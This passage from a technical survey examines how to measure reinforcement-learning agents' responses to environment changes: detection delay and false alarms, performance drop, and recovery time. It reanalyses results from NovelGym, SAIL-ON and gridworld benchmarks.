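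Zollicoffer and colleagues' method, the KL bound, compares the world model's prediction from memory with its inference after receiving the current image. It reports a change when the two differ by more than a limit supplied by the model. The main competing method, RIQN, uses several models to predict each feature of the next observation and adds up their errors until the sum crosses a threshold. They tuned RIQN's settings for each environment.

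| Change | KL bound: delay error (steps) | KL bound: false alarms | RIQN: delay error (steps) | RIQN: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava in the Door Key room | 0.11 | ≤ 1% | ≤ 0.01 | 52% |
| Invisible cars in Freeway | ≤ 0.01 | ≤ 1% | 2.87 | 24% |
| One-armed play in Boxing | 52.6 | ≤ 1% | 347.5 | 17% |
| Strong damping in a cart-and-pole task | 25.0 | ≤ 1% | 1.66 | up to 68% |

The KL bound detected changes faster in most of the Atari games, while RIQN was faster in many of the control tasks. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that RIQN may be faster there because it raises false alarms more readily. The lava result may have the same explanation. If the false-alarm rates are per step, RIQN raised an alarm on about every second step in a room where nothing had changed, so an immediate alarm after the lava appeared doesn't show that RIQN detected it.

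What counts as a false alarm also depends on the agent's experience. In one test by Zollicoffer and colleagues, the change disabled the goal square, but the detector often responded to the view through an open door from the far side. That view had been possible before the change, but the agent had never seen it because it had always crossed the room in one direction during training. The detector was responding to something new to the agent, though not to a change in the environment. When the researchers trained an agent from both sides, the method's accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.91.

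*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also measures delay from the first evidence of a change. In its benchmark, AutumnBench, an agent explores a small gridworld freely and then enters a version in which one rule changes partway through. The agent has to name the first step at which its observations conflict with the old rules. The exact step scores 1, a later step gets partial credit, and an earlier step scores 0, so one score combines delay and false alarms.

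People scored higher on this task than five language models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison somewhat favors people, because Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile score from 20 human attempts at each problem but gave each model one attempt.

In 17 of AutumnBench's 43 worlds, chance affects what happens next, so one surprising step does not prove that a rule has changed. The agent has to decide how much evidence to wait for.

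### What a shorter delay costs

The statistical theory of this decision is called quickest change detection. In the basic version, observations X₁, X₂, … arrive one at a time. They follow the probability distribution f₀ until an unknown moment and a different distribution f₁ from then on. A detector is a rule for when to stop and raise the alarm, and τ is the observation at which it does so.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) measures false alarms by the average run length, E∞[τ], which is the average number of observations before an alarm when no change ever happens. The false-alarm rate is 1 divided by this number. The usual aim, as described in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), is to make the detection delay as short as possible while keeping the average run length above a chosen minimum.

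The delay needs a careful definition because it depends on when the change comes and what came before it. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), no detector has the shortest expected delay for every possible moment of change under such a minimum. Gary Lorden, a statistician, proposed in 1971 to judge a detector by its worst case:

Lorden's delay = the largest value, over all change points n and all earlier observations, of E[(τ − n)⁺ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁].

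The ⁺ turns negative values into 0, so an early alarm adds nothing to the delay. Xie and colleagues note that Lorden's original formula included an extra 1 to penalize stopping at the change point itself. NovPhy's and SAIL-ON's delays differ by the same 1.

Moshe Pollak's later criterion averages over the earlier observations and counts only cases with no false alarm. SAIL-ON's average also excludes cases with false alarms. But the theory assumes that observations continue until the detector raises an alarm, so every change is eventually detected. SAIL-ON's trials can end before the detector raises an alarm, so its average also leaves out the slowest cases.

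Suppose an agent fails 10% of normal tasks and 80% of changed ones, and reports a change after k failures in a row. If each task fails with probability q, the average wait for k failures in a row is 1/q + 1/q² + … + 1/qᵏ tasks. This formula gives the average run length when q = 0.1 and the delay when q = 0.8, so raising k increases both.

| Failures in a row before a report | Average run length (tasks) | Average delay, counting the reporting task | False alarm within 20 normal tasks |
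|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.25 | 88% |
| 2 | 110 | 2.8 | 16% |
| 3 | 1,110 | 4.8 | 1.6% |

These are worst-case delays in Lorden's sense because they assume that the agent passed the last normal task and starts its run of failures from zero. Each additional failure required for an alarm adds about two tasks of delay and makes false alarms about ten times rarer. A detector with a delay of 1.25 tasks would give a false alarm in nearly nine trials out of ten, so reporting only its delay could make it seem excellent.

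The last column also depends on the length of the normal phase. With three failures required, it would rise to about 36% over 500 normal tasks, but the average run length would stay the same.

Xie and colleagues give an example with a much fainter change. Their observations vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and from observation 500 onwards they vary around 0.1, a shift too small to see on a graph. The detector is CUSUM, which adds up the evidence for a change and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

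Wₙ = max(Wₙ₋₁ + log(f₁(Xₙ) ÷ f₀(Xₙ)), 0).

The detector raises an alarm when its statistic W reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112, long before the change. These figures come from a single simulated run, so 60 is not an average delay.

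There is a limit to how well any detector can do. When the false-alarm rate α is very small, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

|log α| ÷ D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between f₁ and f₀, the average amount of evidence that one observation provides once the change has happened. Both Lorden's and Pollak's delays obey this limit, and CUSUM approaches it. In the pass-or-fail example D is about 1.36, so making false alarms ten times rarer costs the best possible detector about 1.7 tasks. In the example with the faint shift D is only 0.005, and the same improvement costs about 460 observations.

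If D is 0, waiting longer does not help detect the change. For the agent in the room with two keys, D is 0 until it tries the old key. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) calls such cases an information-theoretic failure of passive detection, rather than a weakness of a particular test, and argues for agents that act to find out whether the environment has changed.

SAIL-ON's software shows the trade-off between delay and false alarms by calculating detection results at nine thresholds, from 0.175 to 0.9, so one agent can have nine delays. Lowering the threshold never makes the agent's first report of a change later, but it can cause a false alarm by moving that report to before the change.

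### Alarms that would have sounded anyway

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reported the false-alarm counts needed to judge a detection delay. In their two-agent task, one agent sees which color marks the goal and sends a message, and the other has to interpret the message and move to the right landmark. After 20,000 of the 40,000 training episodes, they changed either the colors or the rule for which landmark earns reward. They ran each kind of change three times and compared three detectors, all based on the agents' reward.

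| Detector | Delay after the reward change (episodes) | Reports before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed reward | 103.7 | 298.3 |
| Patterns of Past Rewards (their method) | 250.7 | 10.7 |
| Unprocessed reward | 18,424 (detected in 1 run of 3) | 0 |

The smoothed-reward detector had the shortest delay, 103.7 episodes, but this is no evidence that it detected the change. It made 298 reports in 20,000 episodes, or about one every 67 episodes. A detector reporting at random at that rate would take about 67 episodes on average to make its first report after any given moment, whether or not anything had changed, and the actual delay was longer than that. Patterns of Past Rewards gave a false report about once every 1,900 episodes, so its delay of 251 episodes is far shorter than chance would explain, although it was measured over only three runs.

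The method's results depend heavily on its settings. In the color-change runs, a more sensitive setting cut the delay from 262 episodes to 142 but raised the number of early reports from 8 to 44. A less sensitive setting produced no reports. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva chose their final setting by comparing results on these color-change runs, so the reward-change runs are a fairer test of it.

Under SAIL-ON's definition, the two faster detectors would have no correctly detected trials, because both reported a change too early in every run. The unprocessed-reward detector would rank first with one in three, despite taking 18,424 episodes. Disqualifying a trial for one false alarm is reasonable after 20 normal tasks but very strict after 20,000 episodes.

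### Detecting changes in smart homes

*Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves and colleagues) reports all three SAIL-ON measures for several detectors, which makes the results easier to interpret. The agent has to identify a resident's current activity, such as cooking or sleeping, from motion, door, light and temperature sensors in the home. Each trial lasts 200 simulated days, based on recordings from four real homes, and the change comes at a random point between days 30 and 50. There are eight types of change, with 90 trials for each.

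Their system, OTACON, learns how probable different sensor readings are and detects lasting shifts in how surprising new readings are. They compared it with two standard detectors. DDM monitors the agent's errors for a rise, and IncKS monitors individual features of the data for shifts. Each cell below gives the average number of missed days, the percentage of correct trials and the percentage of trials with a false alarm.

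| Change | OTACON | DDM | IncKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional sensors switch on | 103.0 / 17% / 0% | 47.6 / 19% / 80% | 9.3 / 22% / 78% |
| Visitors in the home | 0.9 / 91% / 9% | 0.0 / 2% / 98% | 16.2 / 87% / 14% |
| Cold sets off motion sensors | 36.5 / 57% / 11% | 18.7 / 7% / 92% | 29.7 / 90% / 9% |
| Resident pretends to leave home | 18.7 / 87% / 0% | 1.6 / 24% / 76% | 1.9 / 28% / 72% |

DDM has the shortest delay for three of these four changes, including 0.0 for visitors. The visitors figure comes from only two of 90 trials, because DDM had already raised a false alarm in the other 88. A detector that goes off this easily will rarely reach the change without a false alarm, and when it does, it is likely to go off soon afterwards for reasons unrelated to the change.

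When sensors were added, OTACON and DDM had almost the same percentage of correct trials, but OTACON missed the change in 83% of trials, while DDM signaled it too early in 80%. Missing the change did little harm in this case because the new sensors did not make the agent's predictions worse.

Holder and colleagues conclude that OTACON is better overall than the standard detectors. The false-alarm figures mostly support this, but IncKS did better on all three measures when cold affected the motion sensors. The comparison also depends on tuning. With its default settings, DDM raised a false alarm in every trial, and Holder and colleagues adjusted both standard detectors until the results improved. The results therefore show only one balance between speed and false alarms for each detector. A fairer test would compare the three detectors' delays at the same false-alarm rate.

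Ignoring the data and always reporting a change on day 51 would give no false alarms and about 10 missed days on average. OTACON, which did not know the range of days on which the change could occur, missed fewer days than that for only two of the eight types of change.

Holder and colleagues considered that an agent might deliberately delay reporting a change to avoid false alarms. Their setup discourages this because the agent learns whether its activity labels were right only after it has reported a change. An agent that waits too long keeps making the same mistakes, which lowers its accuracy.

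## How far performance falls

Until an agent has learned from a change, it keeps acting on what it knew before, and its score usually falls. To measure the drop, an experimenter has to decide which scores count as "before" and "after", and whether the agent may learn during the test.

### Choosing the two scores

*NovelGym* calls its version of the drop novelty impact:

novelty impact = success rate before the change − success rate immediately after it.

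The first rate is the agent's success rate once its training has met a convergence criterion. The second is its success rate in the changed world before any further training. An impact of 1 means the agent always succeeded before the change and always fails immediately after it.

A final level is a fair starting point for an agent that has stopped improving. If the agent is still improving, averaging over a long window understates its performance just before the change. For example, if its success rate climbs steadily from 0.6 to 0.9 over the window, the average is 0.75. A fall to 0.5 is then measured as a drop of 0.25, although the success rate fell by 0.4. A shorter window reduces this error, but it contains fewer episodes, so chance affects the average more.

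In his thesis, Balloch measures the drop from the agent's highest score before the change, which tends to exaggerate the drop when scores are noisy. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 90% and an experimenter tests it ten times, with 20 episodes in each test. The best of the ten results will be about 99% on average. If the environment stays the same and the next test gives 90%, the agent appears to have lost 9 percentage points.

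The score after the change is harder to measure while the agent is still learning, because each episode may restore some of the lost performance, as one episode seemed to do in the NovGrid door task. Only the first episode after the change is unaffected by new learning, and it gives a single success or failure. If the experimenter freezes the agent, they can run as many test episodes as they need. With 100 episodes and a success rate near 0.5, the standard error is 0.05.

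The score before the change should come from a frozen agent too. Agents often take random actions during training to explore, and a frozen test may leave these out. Subtracting a frozen test score from a training score would then mix the effect of the change with the effect of exploration.

In NovelGym's results, averaged over ten runs, the size of the drop depends on the type of agent. Transfer RL is a reinforcement learner that keeps the network it trained before the change. RapidLearn is the planning agent that starts learning only when an action fails. Both had a success rate of 1 before every change.

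| Change | Novelty impact: RapidLearn | Novelty impact: Transfer RL |
|---|---|---|
| Trees need an axe | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Trader needs more distance | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Fence around the oaks | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Crafting table on fire | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chest with all ingredients | – | 0.01 |

*NovelGym* suggests that RapidLearn loses less performance because it adapts in a more targeted way. Luck may also contribute, because RapidLearn's learner only has to reach a state from which the plan works again, and even an untrained learner might break a fence or step back from the trader by accident. If so, RapidLearn's figures would understate the damage to its plan, since some of that damage was repaired by accident.

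The chest test also serves as an unplanned control for the shorter episode limit that NovelGym's learners face after a change. Transfer RL's old policy still worked with the chest in the room, and its success rate barely changed. If the same limit applied in all these tests, the shorter episodes caused little of the drop in the others.

### Two meanings of "resilience"

Balloch and colleagues and Balloch's later thesis both report a number called resilience, but they calculate it differently:

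resilience (2022 paper) = frozen agent's score after the change − random agent's score after the change

resilience (thesis) = agent's maximum score before the change − frozen agent's score after the change

A higher number is better under the first definition and worse under the second. The two definitions can also rank agents in opposite orders, as in this invented example.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
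|---|---|---|
| Maximum score before the change | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Frozen score after the change | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Random agent's score after the change | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Resilience, 2022 paper (higher is better) | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Resilience, thesis (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Agent A is more resilient according to the paper, but agent B is according to the thesis. A's performance fell further because it started higher, but A still does the task better than B.

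The 2022 paper's formula contains no score from before the change, so it can't measure a drop in performance, although the paper describes it as the drop-off relative to a random agent. For any one change, the random agent's score is the same for every agent tested, so the measure ranks agents in the same order as their frozen scores.

The random agent's score matters more when an experimenter compares different changes. Balloch and colleagues note that a shortcut may let a random agent earn more. Suppose one change unlocks a door. The trained agent still scores 0.95, but the random agent's score rises from 0 to 0.30, so the trained agent's resilience is 0.65. Under another change, the trained agent's score falls from 0.95 to 0.70 and the random agent still scores 0, so the resilience is 0.70. By the 2022 definition, the trained agent is more resilient to the second change, even though only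 that change lowered its score.

### Five changes in one gridworld

In *A Unified Causal-Origin Taxonomy of Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested how the drop in performance depends on which part of the environment changes. Their agents look for a goal in a 30×30 gridworld with ten fixed obstacles. At each step an agent can move in one of four directions or stay still, and it sees only a square region around itself.

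They trained three kinds of agent: DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, and A2C and PPO, which learn from experience gathered with their current policies. Each run lasted 400 episodes, and the agents kept learning throughout. At episode 250, the experimenters changed one of the following:

- where the agent starts
- how the environment's state becomes an observation
- how the policy's output becomes an action, which can change if the policy runs at lower numerical precision, for instance
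- where each action leads
- how the environment gives rewards

They ran every combination of agent and change five times, along with a control in which nothing changed.

To put different kinds of score on one scale, Wibowo and colleagues choose a lowest and a highest possible score for the task and convert each score M to

Z = (M − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest).

For success rates, the limits are 0 and 1, so Z is the success rate itself. The immediate shift impact is then

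immediate shift impact = Z at the first observation after the change − Z at the last observation before it.

A loss is positive in NovelGym's formula but negative here. An earlier version of the same paper also made losses positive, and it subtracted the first score after the change from the average of a whole window before the change, so impacts from the two versions are not directly comparable.

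### How smoothing hides a drop

When the observations changed, the immediate impact on DQN's success was only −0.016. Wibowo and colleagues interpret this measure as immediate generalization, so DQN appeared to cope almost perfectly at first. But its success rate later fell from 0.958 to 0.168.

The likely explanation is that the paper's success rate is an average over the preceding 50 episodes. Each new episode replaces the oldest one, so the average can't move by more than 1/50, or 0.02, at a time. Even an agent that always succeeded before the change and always failed after it would have an immediate impact of only −0.02.

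This explanation is an inference from the paper's definitions, but the reported numbers fit it closely. If each run's average can only fall by 0.02, stay the same or rise by 0.02, the mean change across five runs must be a multiple of 0.004. All the reported immediate impacts on success are multiples of 0.004. Without smoothing, a single episode in each of five runs could only produce multiples of 0.2.

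The figure of −0.016 is a mean over five runs, so the five changes must add up to −0.08. This means the average fell by 0.02 in four runs and stayed the same in the fifth. In those four runs, DQN failed the first episode after the environment changed, so it succeeded in at most one of its five first attempts, compared with about 96% of attempts before. Five episodes are too few for a precise estimate, but the immediate drop was clearly much larger than 0.016.

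### The first score, the lowest score and the average

Wibowo and colleagues also report the lowest score in a window after the change, and the mean performance change:

mean performance change = average Z in the window after the change − average Z in the window before it.

They suggest, for example, windows covering the last 10% of the period before the change and the first 70% of the period after it. In their experiment, these would be 25 and 105 episodes long.

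Smoothing affects the three measures very differently. Suppose an agent always succeeds before the change, fails the next 20 episodes, and then always succeeds again.

| Measure | Individual episodes | Average over 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate impact | −1 | −0.02 |
| Lowest score in the window | 0 | 0.60 |
| Mean performance change | −0.19 | −0.19 |

Averaging spreads each failure over 50 points on the curve, lowering each point by 0.02. In this example all those points lie inside the window, so the total loss stays the same. But if the agent keeps failing until the end of the window, some of the points lowered by the later failures lie outside it. The mean change is then −0.77 with averaging and −1 without it.

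The lowest score needs some smoothing, because in a series of individual successes and failures it is 0 as soon as the agent fails once, which even an excellent agent will eventually do. It also tends to be lower in a longer window, which gives the agent more chances to have a bad spell. The no-change control's lowest score over the same episodes shows how far the agent would have dipped without the change.

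Averaging several runs can make the drop in performance look smaller than it is. Suppose two runs start at a score of 1, and the first falls to 0.2 and returns to 1 before the second falls to 0.2. The average of their lowest scores is 0.2, but the lowest point on their averaged curve is 0.6.

Testing too rarely can miss a dip entirely. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) tested systems that learn one task after another. Tests at the end of each task missed a large temporary drop in performance on earlier tasks, which appeared only in tests after every update. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in four reinforcement learning algorithms. For two of them, the training curves had pronounced dips, but networks interpolated between saved checkpoints scored close to the checkpoints' levels on the first task.

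Both works measure performance on an old task while the agent learns a new one, so their dips are forgetting, not performance drops as defined here. But infrequent testing can hide either kind of dip. If an agent fails for 5,000 steps after a change and the experimenter tests it only every 50,000 steps, the results may show no failure.

The mean change, like an average over the whole run, can be the same for a deep, brief fall and a shallow, lasting one. The immediate drop doesn't show how long a loss lasts. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) compares 20 models in 18 changing environments and finds that the initial disruption poorly predicted the loss that remained several tasks later.

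### Agents with little to lose

A drop of 20 points is much more serious for an agent that scored 25 than for one that scored 90. Researchers therefore often divide by the earlier score:

relative loss = (score before − score after) ÷ score before × 100%.

Wibowo and colleagues calculated relative losses from the published results of RL-ViGen, a benchmark in which agents train in one visual setting and are tested in others without further learning. The figures below are for four learning methods in a driving simulator, where agents trained in normal conditions and were then tested under the hardest changes in weather and lighting. The scores from before the change are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read them off published learning curves.

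| Method | Score before | Score after | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM | 92.4 | 45 | 47.4 | 51% |
| DrQ | 38.4 | 23 | 15.4 | 40% |
| SVEA | 90.4 | 22 | 68.4 | 76% |
| SGQN | 49.2 | 6.4 | 42.8 | 87% |

SGQN lost fewer points than SRM only because it started with just 49.2. It ended with 6.4 points, while SRM still had 45. Relative loss more sensibly ranks SRM above SGQN, but it also ranks DrQ above SRM, although SRM's final score was almost twice DrQ's.

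Neither kind of loss can replace the scores themselves, because an agent that fails both before and after a change has a drop of zero. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) similarly warns that its measure of how well a system maintains performance captures changes in performance, not the absolute level.

A floor effect occurs when scores are so close to the minimum that they can hardly fall further. In RL-ViGen's robot-hand tasks, the method VRL3 succeeded in 90% of attempts in training but 0% after either an easy or a hard change of colors, so the hard change appears to have had no further effect. Another method, PIE-G, fell from 86% in training to 65% after the easy change and 60% after the hard one. Wibowo and colleagues attribute the lack of variation in VRL3's scores to persistent poor performance, not robustness.

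Floor effects also make different changes look equally severe. In NovelGym, Transfer RL had a novelty impact of 1.00 for both the axe and the fence, but needed about 114,000 steps to adapt to the axe and 702,000 to the fence. This is evidence against *NovelGym*'s claim that larger impacts correspond to longer adaptation times for every agent and change. An agent that fails at the last of a task's 13 steps gets the same success rate as one that fails at the first. Counting completed steps would show how much of the old solution still worked.

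Relative loss has further problems when scores are near or below zero. A fall from 0.04 to 0.02 is a 50% loss, though the difference may be two episodes in a hundred. When the driving simulator's road layout changed, the method CURL ended with a score of −2.5, a loss of 103%.

The fixed scale that Wibowo and colleagues use in their gridworld avoids dividing by a small earlier score, but the size of the drop depends on the limits they choose. A fall in return from −100 to −200 is a drop of 0.1 if the limits are −1,000 and 0, but 0.5 if they are −200 and 0. Drops on this scale are therefore comparable only between experiments that use the same task and the same limits.

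### When a change raises the score

If a change makes the task easier, the drop can be zero or negative. In the same driving tests, SVEA scored about 90 in training and 98 after an easy change of weather, a relative loss of −8%. The training score was read off a graph, so such a small gain may not be real.

As with the unlocked door, an agent can miss a new shortcut without its performance dropping at all. In one experiment in Balloch's thesis, lava that had been deadly became safe to cross. Some of the learning agents eventually scored higher than before the change, while others never found the new route.

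Success rates are especially poor at measuring improvement because they can't rise above 1. Transfer RL, for example, already succeeded every time before NovelGym added the chest. To measure such benefits, *NovelGym* also compares how long the agent takes to solve the task before the change and after adapting to it. After a fixed 24,000 steps of further training with the chest, the difference was −3.5, with a standard deviation of 3.13 across runs.

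The −3.5 seems to be a small saving in time. *NovelGym* defines the difference as the time before minus the time after, which would make −3.5 a slowdown. However, its results table marks lower values as better, and the differences are large and positive for changes that add work, such as the fence, so the table seems to use the time after minus the time before. If the unit is time steps, Transfer RL gained very little from a chest that contained every ingredient it needed.

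Some reported gains do not come from a change in the agent's environment. Wibowo and colleagues report results for PPO controlling a simulated running robot, with random noise added to different signals. Noise in the observations cut the score from 5,751 to 901, while noise in the rewards raised it 18%, to 6,812. But they added the observation noise only during testing and the reward noise only during training. The 18% gain therefore compares two separately trained policies and can't be read as a negative drop.

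## Recovery time and adaptation efficiency

As an agent learns how the changed environment works, its score usually rises again. Researchers can report very different recovery times for the same rise because they choose different targets, count interaction in different units, and use different methods to handle runs that never reach the target.

### Four targets for one curve

In this invented example, an agent succeeded in 90% of episodes before the change. The experimenter tests it every 100 episodes afterwards.

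| Episodes after the change | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Four common rules give four different answers:

| Rule | Target | Recovery time (episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | 0.70 | 400 |
| Share of pre-change performance | 90% of 0.90, or 0.81 | Not reached |
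| Share of the agent's own final level | 95% of 0.80, or 0.76 | 500 |
| Convergence test | Three tests in a row within 0.01 of each other | 900 |

A fixed score makes sense as the threshold for recovery when the task has a real requirement, as when a robot is useless below 70%. But an agent that scored 0.99 before the change can lose a lot and still count as recovered, while one that scored 0.60 has to do better than it ever did.

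When the recovery target is a share of each agent's own pre-change performance, weak agents have an easy target. The target can also be impossible to reach if the change makes the task harder. Measured recovery time depends on the share chosen. At 80% instead of 90%, the agent in the example would have recovered after 400 episodes.

Every agent reaches 95% of its own final level by the end of the run, so this rule leaves no missing values. But an agent stuck at 0.10 from the first episode counts as recovering immediately. The target also depends on the length of the run. If the experimenter had stopped at episode 300, the final level would have been 0.65, the target about 0.62 and the recovery time 300 episodes.

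A convergence test measures when learning has stopped, and the measured time includes the time needed to confirm this. In the example, the agent first scored 0.80 at episode 800 but did not satisfy the test until episode 900.

If a single test at the target counts as recovery, noise can make any of these times too short. Suppose an agent's true success rate has settled at 85%, the target is 90%, and each test has 20 episodes. The agent has about a 40% chance of reaching the target in any one test, and a better than 90% chance of reaching it at least once in five tests. Requiring the agent to reach the target in several consecutive tests makes false recoveries rarer, but adds to the recorded time.

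### Steps, episodes and computing time

Episodes are a poor unit for measuring recovery time when their length depends on how well the agent performs. If failed episodes run to a limit of 400 steps and successful ones take 100, 50 failures use 20,000 steps and 50 successes use 5,000. Two agents that both recover in 50 episodes could therefore differ fourfold in the number of steps they needed.

Steps are usually the better measure of how long a robot spends acting in the world, but they leave out the time it spends computing. *NovelGym* allows adaptation time to be measured in time steps, actions or seconds of processor time, and reports its results in steps. The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. If one agent needs 10,000 steps at 0.01 seconds of computing each and another needs 50,000 at 0.001 seconds, the first needs fewer steps but 100 seconds of computing, while the second needs only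 50 seconds. The choice matters most for agents that plan, or that practise inside a learned model, because they replace interaction with computing.

### A target that two of three agents had never reached

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed target of 0.90 for their gridworld experiment. Their formula has three cases:

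- recovery time = 0, if the score never falls below its pre-change average or never falls below the target
- recovery time = t_hit − t_shift, if the agent has to recover and reaches the target
- recovery time = H_post, if the agent has to recover and does not reach the target.

Here t_shift is the last episode before the change, and H_post is the length of the window after the change, 150 episodes. t_hit is the first episode, at or after the episode with the lowest score, in which the score meets the target. A late dip can therefore lengthen the recovery time. If an agent is back above 0.90 by episode 30 but drops to a new low at episode 100, its recovery time lasts until it recovers from the second drop.

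The 50-episode averaging that made the immediate drops look small also lengthens the recovery times. If an agent that had always succeeded fails the first 20 episodes after the change and none after that, its average does not return to 0.90 until episode 65, when 15 of the 20 failures have left the 50-episode window.

The 0.90 target was below DQN's average before the change (0.958) but above A2C's (0.813) and PPO's (about 0.733). DQN could therefore recover while still a little below its old level, but A2C and PPO had to do better in the changed environment than they had in the original one. Those two agents might have needed many more episodes to reach 0.90 even without a change, and only a no-change control would show how many.

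When the obstacles began to move, the three agents had similar average recovery times but very different outcomes:

| Agent | Success rate before the change | Success rate at the end | Average recovery time (episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.958 | 0.912 | 91.0 |
| A2C | 0.813 | 0.436 | 90.0 |
| PPO | 0.734 | 0.404 | 83.6 |

PPO had the shortest recovery time, although its final success rate was less than half of DQN's. This is probably partly because the formula gives a recovery time of 0, the best possible value, to any run that never falls below its average from before the change. A run that averaged 0.30 before the change and never fell below 0.30 would get a 0 without ever having learned the task well.

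The averages also suggest how many runs failed to recover. In five of the 15 combinations of agent and change, the average over five runs is exactly 30, 60 or 90 episodes. One, two or three unrecovered runs entered as 150 would give exactly these averages if all the other runs scored zero. Other mixtures of times could give the same averages, but an average of five whole numbers can be any multiple of 0.2, so five such round values would be a strange coincidence. If this inference is right, DQN's average of 90 episodes after the change in rewards comes from three runs that never recovered and two that never needed to, and no run took close to 90 episodes to recover.

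### Runs that never recover

A run that ends before the agent recovers gives only a lower limit on recovery time. If the run ends at episode 150, the recovery time is more than 150 episodes and may be infinite. Recording it as 150 understates it, and leaving the run out favors agents that recover either quickly or not at all.

Medical statisticians have the same problem when a study ends before every patient has relapsed. They call the unfinished observations censored and use survival analysis, a set of methods for estimating how long it takes for something to happen when some waits are incomplete. The most common method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, would give the proportion of runs still unrecovered at time t:

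S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ ÷ nᵢ) over all recovery times tᵢ up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of runs that recover at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number that were unrecovered and still under observation just before it.

Suppose that three of five runs recover after 40, 70 and 110 episodes, and the other two have not recovered by episode 150. S, the fraction of runs that have not yet recovered, falls to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 at those three episodes. The median recovery time is 110, the first episode at which S is half or below. Counting the two unrecovered runs as 150 gives an average of 104, and leaving them out gives 73. If the experimenter continues to episode 300 and the two runs still have not recovered, counting them as 300 raises the average to 164, but the median remains 110.

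The estimator is more useful when runs end at different times. If one of the two unrecovered runs had crashed at episode 60, it would count among the runs under observation at episode 40 but not at episode 70. S would then fall to 0.8, 0.53 and 0.27. The estimate is valid only if the reason a run stops is unrelated to the agent's chance of recovering. An experimenter who saves computing time by stopping runs that look unlikely to recover would make recovery look faster than it is.

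An average with capped values is still meaningful if researchers describe it as the average time that runs spend unrecovered within the first 150 episodes, which statisticians call a restricted mean. It does not measure how long recovery takes. Runs that never needed to recover are best counted separately, because being unaffected by a change is different from adapting to it quickly. No method can make up for having only five runs.

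### Planning agents and transfer agents in NovelGym

In the crafting experiments, *NovelGym* tests for convergence over the last five epochs, each of 4,800 steps. The learner must succeed at least 90% of the time and earn an average reward of at least 400. Neither its best success rate nor its best reward may have been higher in the preceding five epochs. Five epochs take 24,000 steps, so even an agent that solves the changed task immediately would seem to need that many to adapt.

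The table shows how many steps the planning agent RapidLearn and the reinforcement learner Transfer RL took to adapt, averaged over ten runs. *Curiosity* means the agent also earned rewards for reaching situations it had predicted badly.

| Change | RapidLearn | RapidLearn with curiosity | Transfer RL | Transfer RL with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees need an axe | 68,160 | 71,040 | 114,240 | 169,440 |
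| Trader needs more distance | 96,480 | 102,720 | 350,880 | 227,040 |
| Fence around the oaks | 66,400 | 69,120 | 701,760 | 854,400 |
| Crafting table on fire | 252,000 | 263,520 | 127,200 | 372,960 |

RapidLearn adapted to the fence more than ten times as fast as Transfer RL because it only had to learn how to return to its plan. Excluding the 24,000 steps that the test requires, it would be about 16 times as fast.

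Plain Transfer RL adapted to the burning table in about half the steps that RapidLearn needed, which contradicts *NovelGym*'s claim that the hybrid agents beat transfer learning on every change. Curiosity did not clearly help. It made RapidLearn slightly slower in all four cases, but by much less than the variation between runs. It appeared to help only Transfer RL with the trader, and a few slow runs could account for that difference, since the standard deviation without curiosity was 237,039 steps.

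The table's figure of 66,400 steps for RapidLearn and the fence may be a misprint or an average over fewer than ten runs. If the convergence test is applied once per epoch, an average over ten runs must be a multiple of 480 steps, and this is the only entry that isn't.

### Area under the curve

Area measures use the whole curve instead of one crossing point. For trials with n changed tasks, Gamage and colleagues define the area under the success curve as

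AUS = (1 ÷ n) × sum over the changed tasks of the share of trials in which the agent passed that task.

This is the average pass rate after the change, from 0 to 1.

The area under the performance curve can distinguish agents that have the same recovery time. Suppose two agents both start passing every task at the 21st of 40 changed tasks, but one failed all of the first 20 and the other passed half of them. Their recovery times are the same, but their areas are 0.50 and 0.75. The area is also less sensitive to small differences in performance near the target. If the target is 0.90, an agent that settles at 0.89 never counts as recovered and one that settles at 0.90 does, although their areas might differ by only 0.01.

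Like an average over the whole run, though, an area mixes the speed of recovery with the final level. These three invented agents have the same area over 40 changed tasks:

| Agent | After the change | First task with a pass rate of 0.75 or more | AUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fails 10 tasks, then passes 80% | 11 | 0.60 |
| B | Passes 60% throughout | Never | 0.60 |
| C | Fails 16 tasks, then passes all | 17 | 0.60 |

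Dividing by the final level F partly separates the two. n × (1 − AUS ÷ F) is the number of tasks' worth of success that an agent lost on the way to its own final level. It is 10 for A, 0 for B and 16 for C. B gets a perfect value because it never improved, so the number means little without F.

### When speed and area disagree

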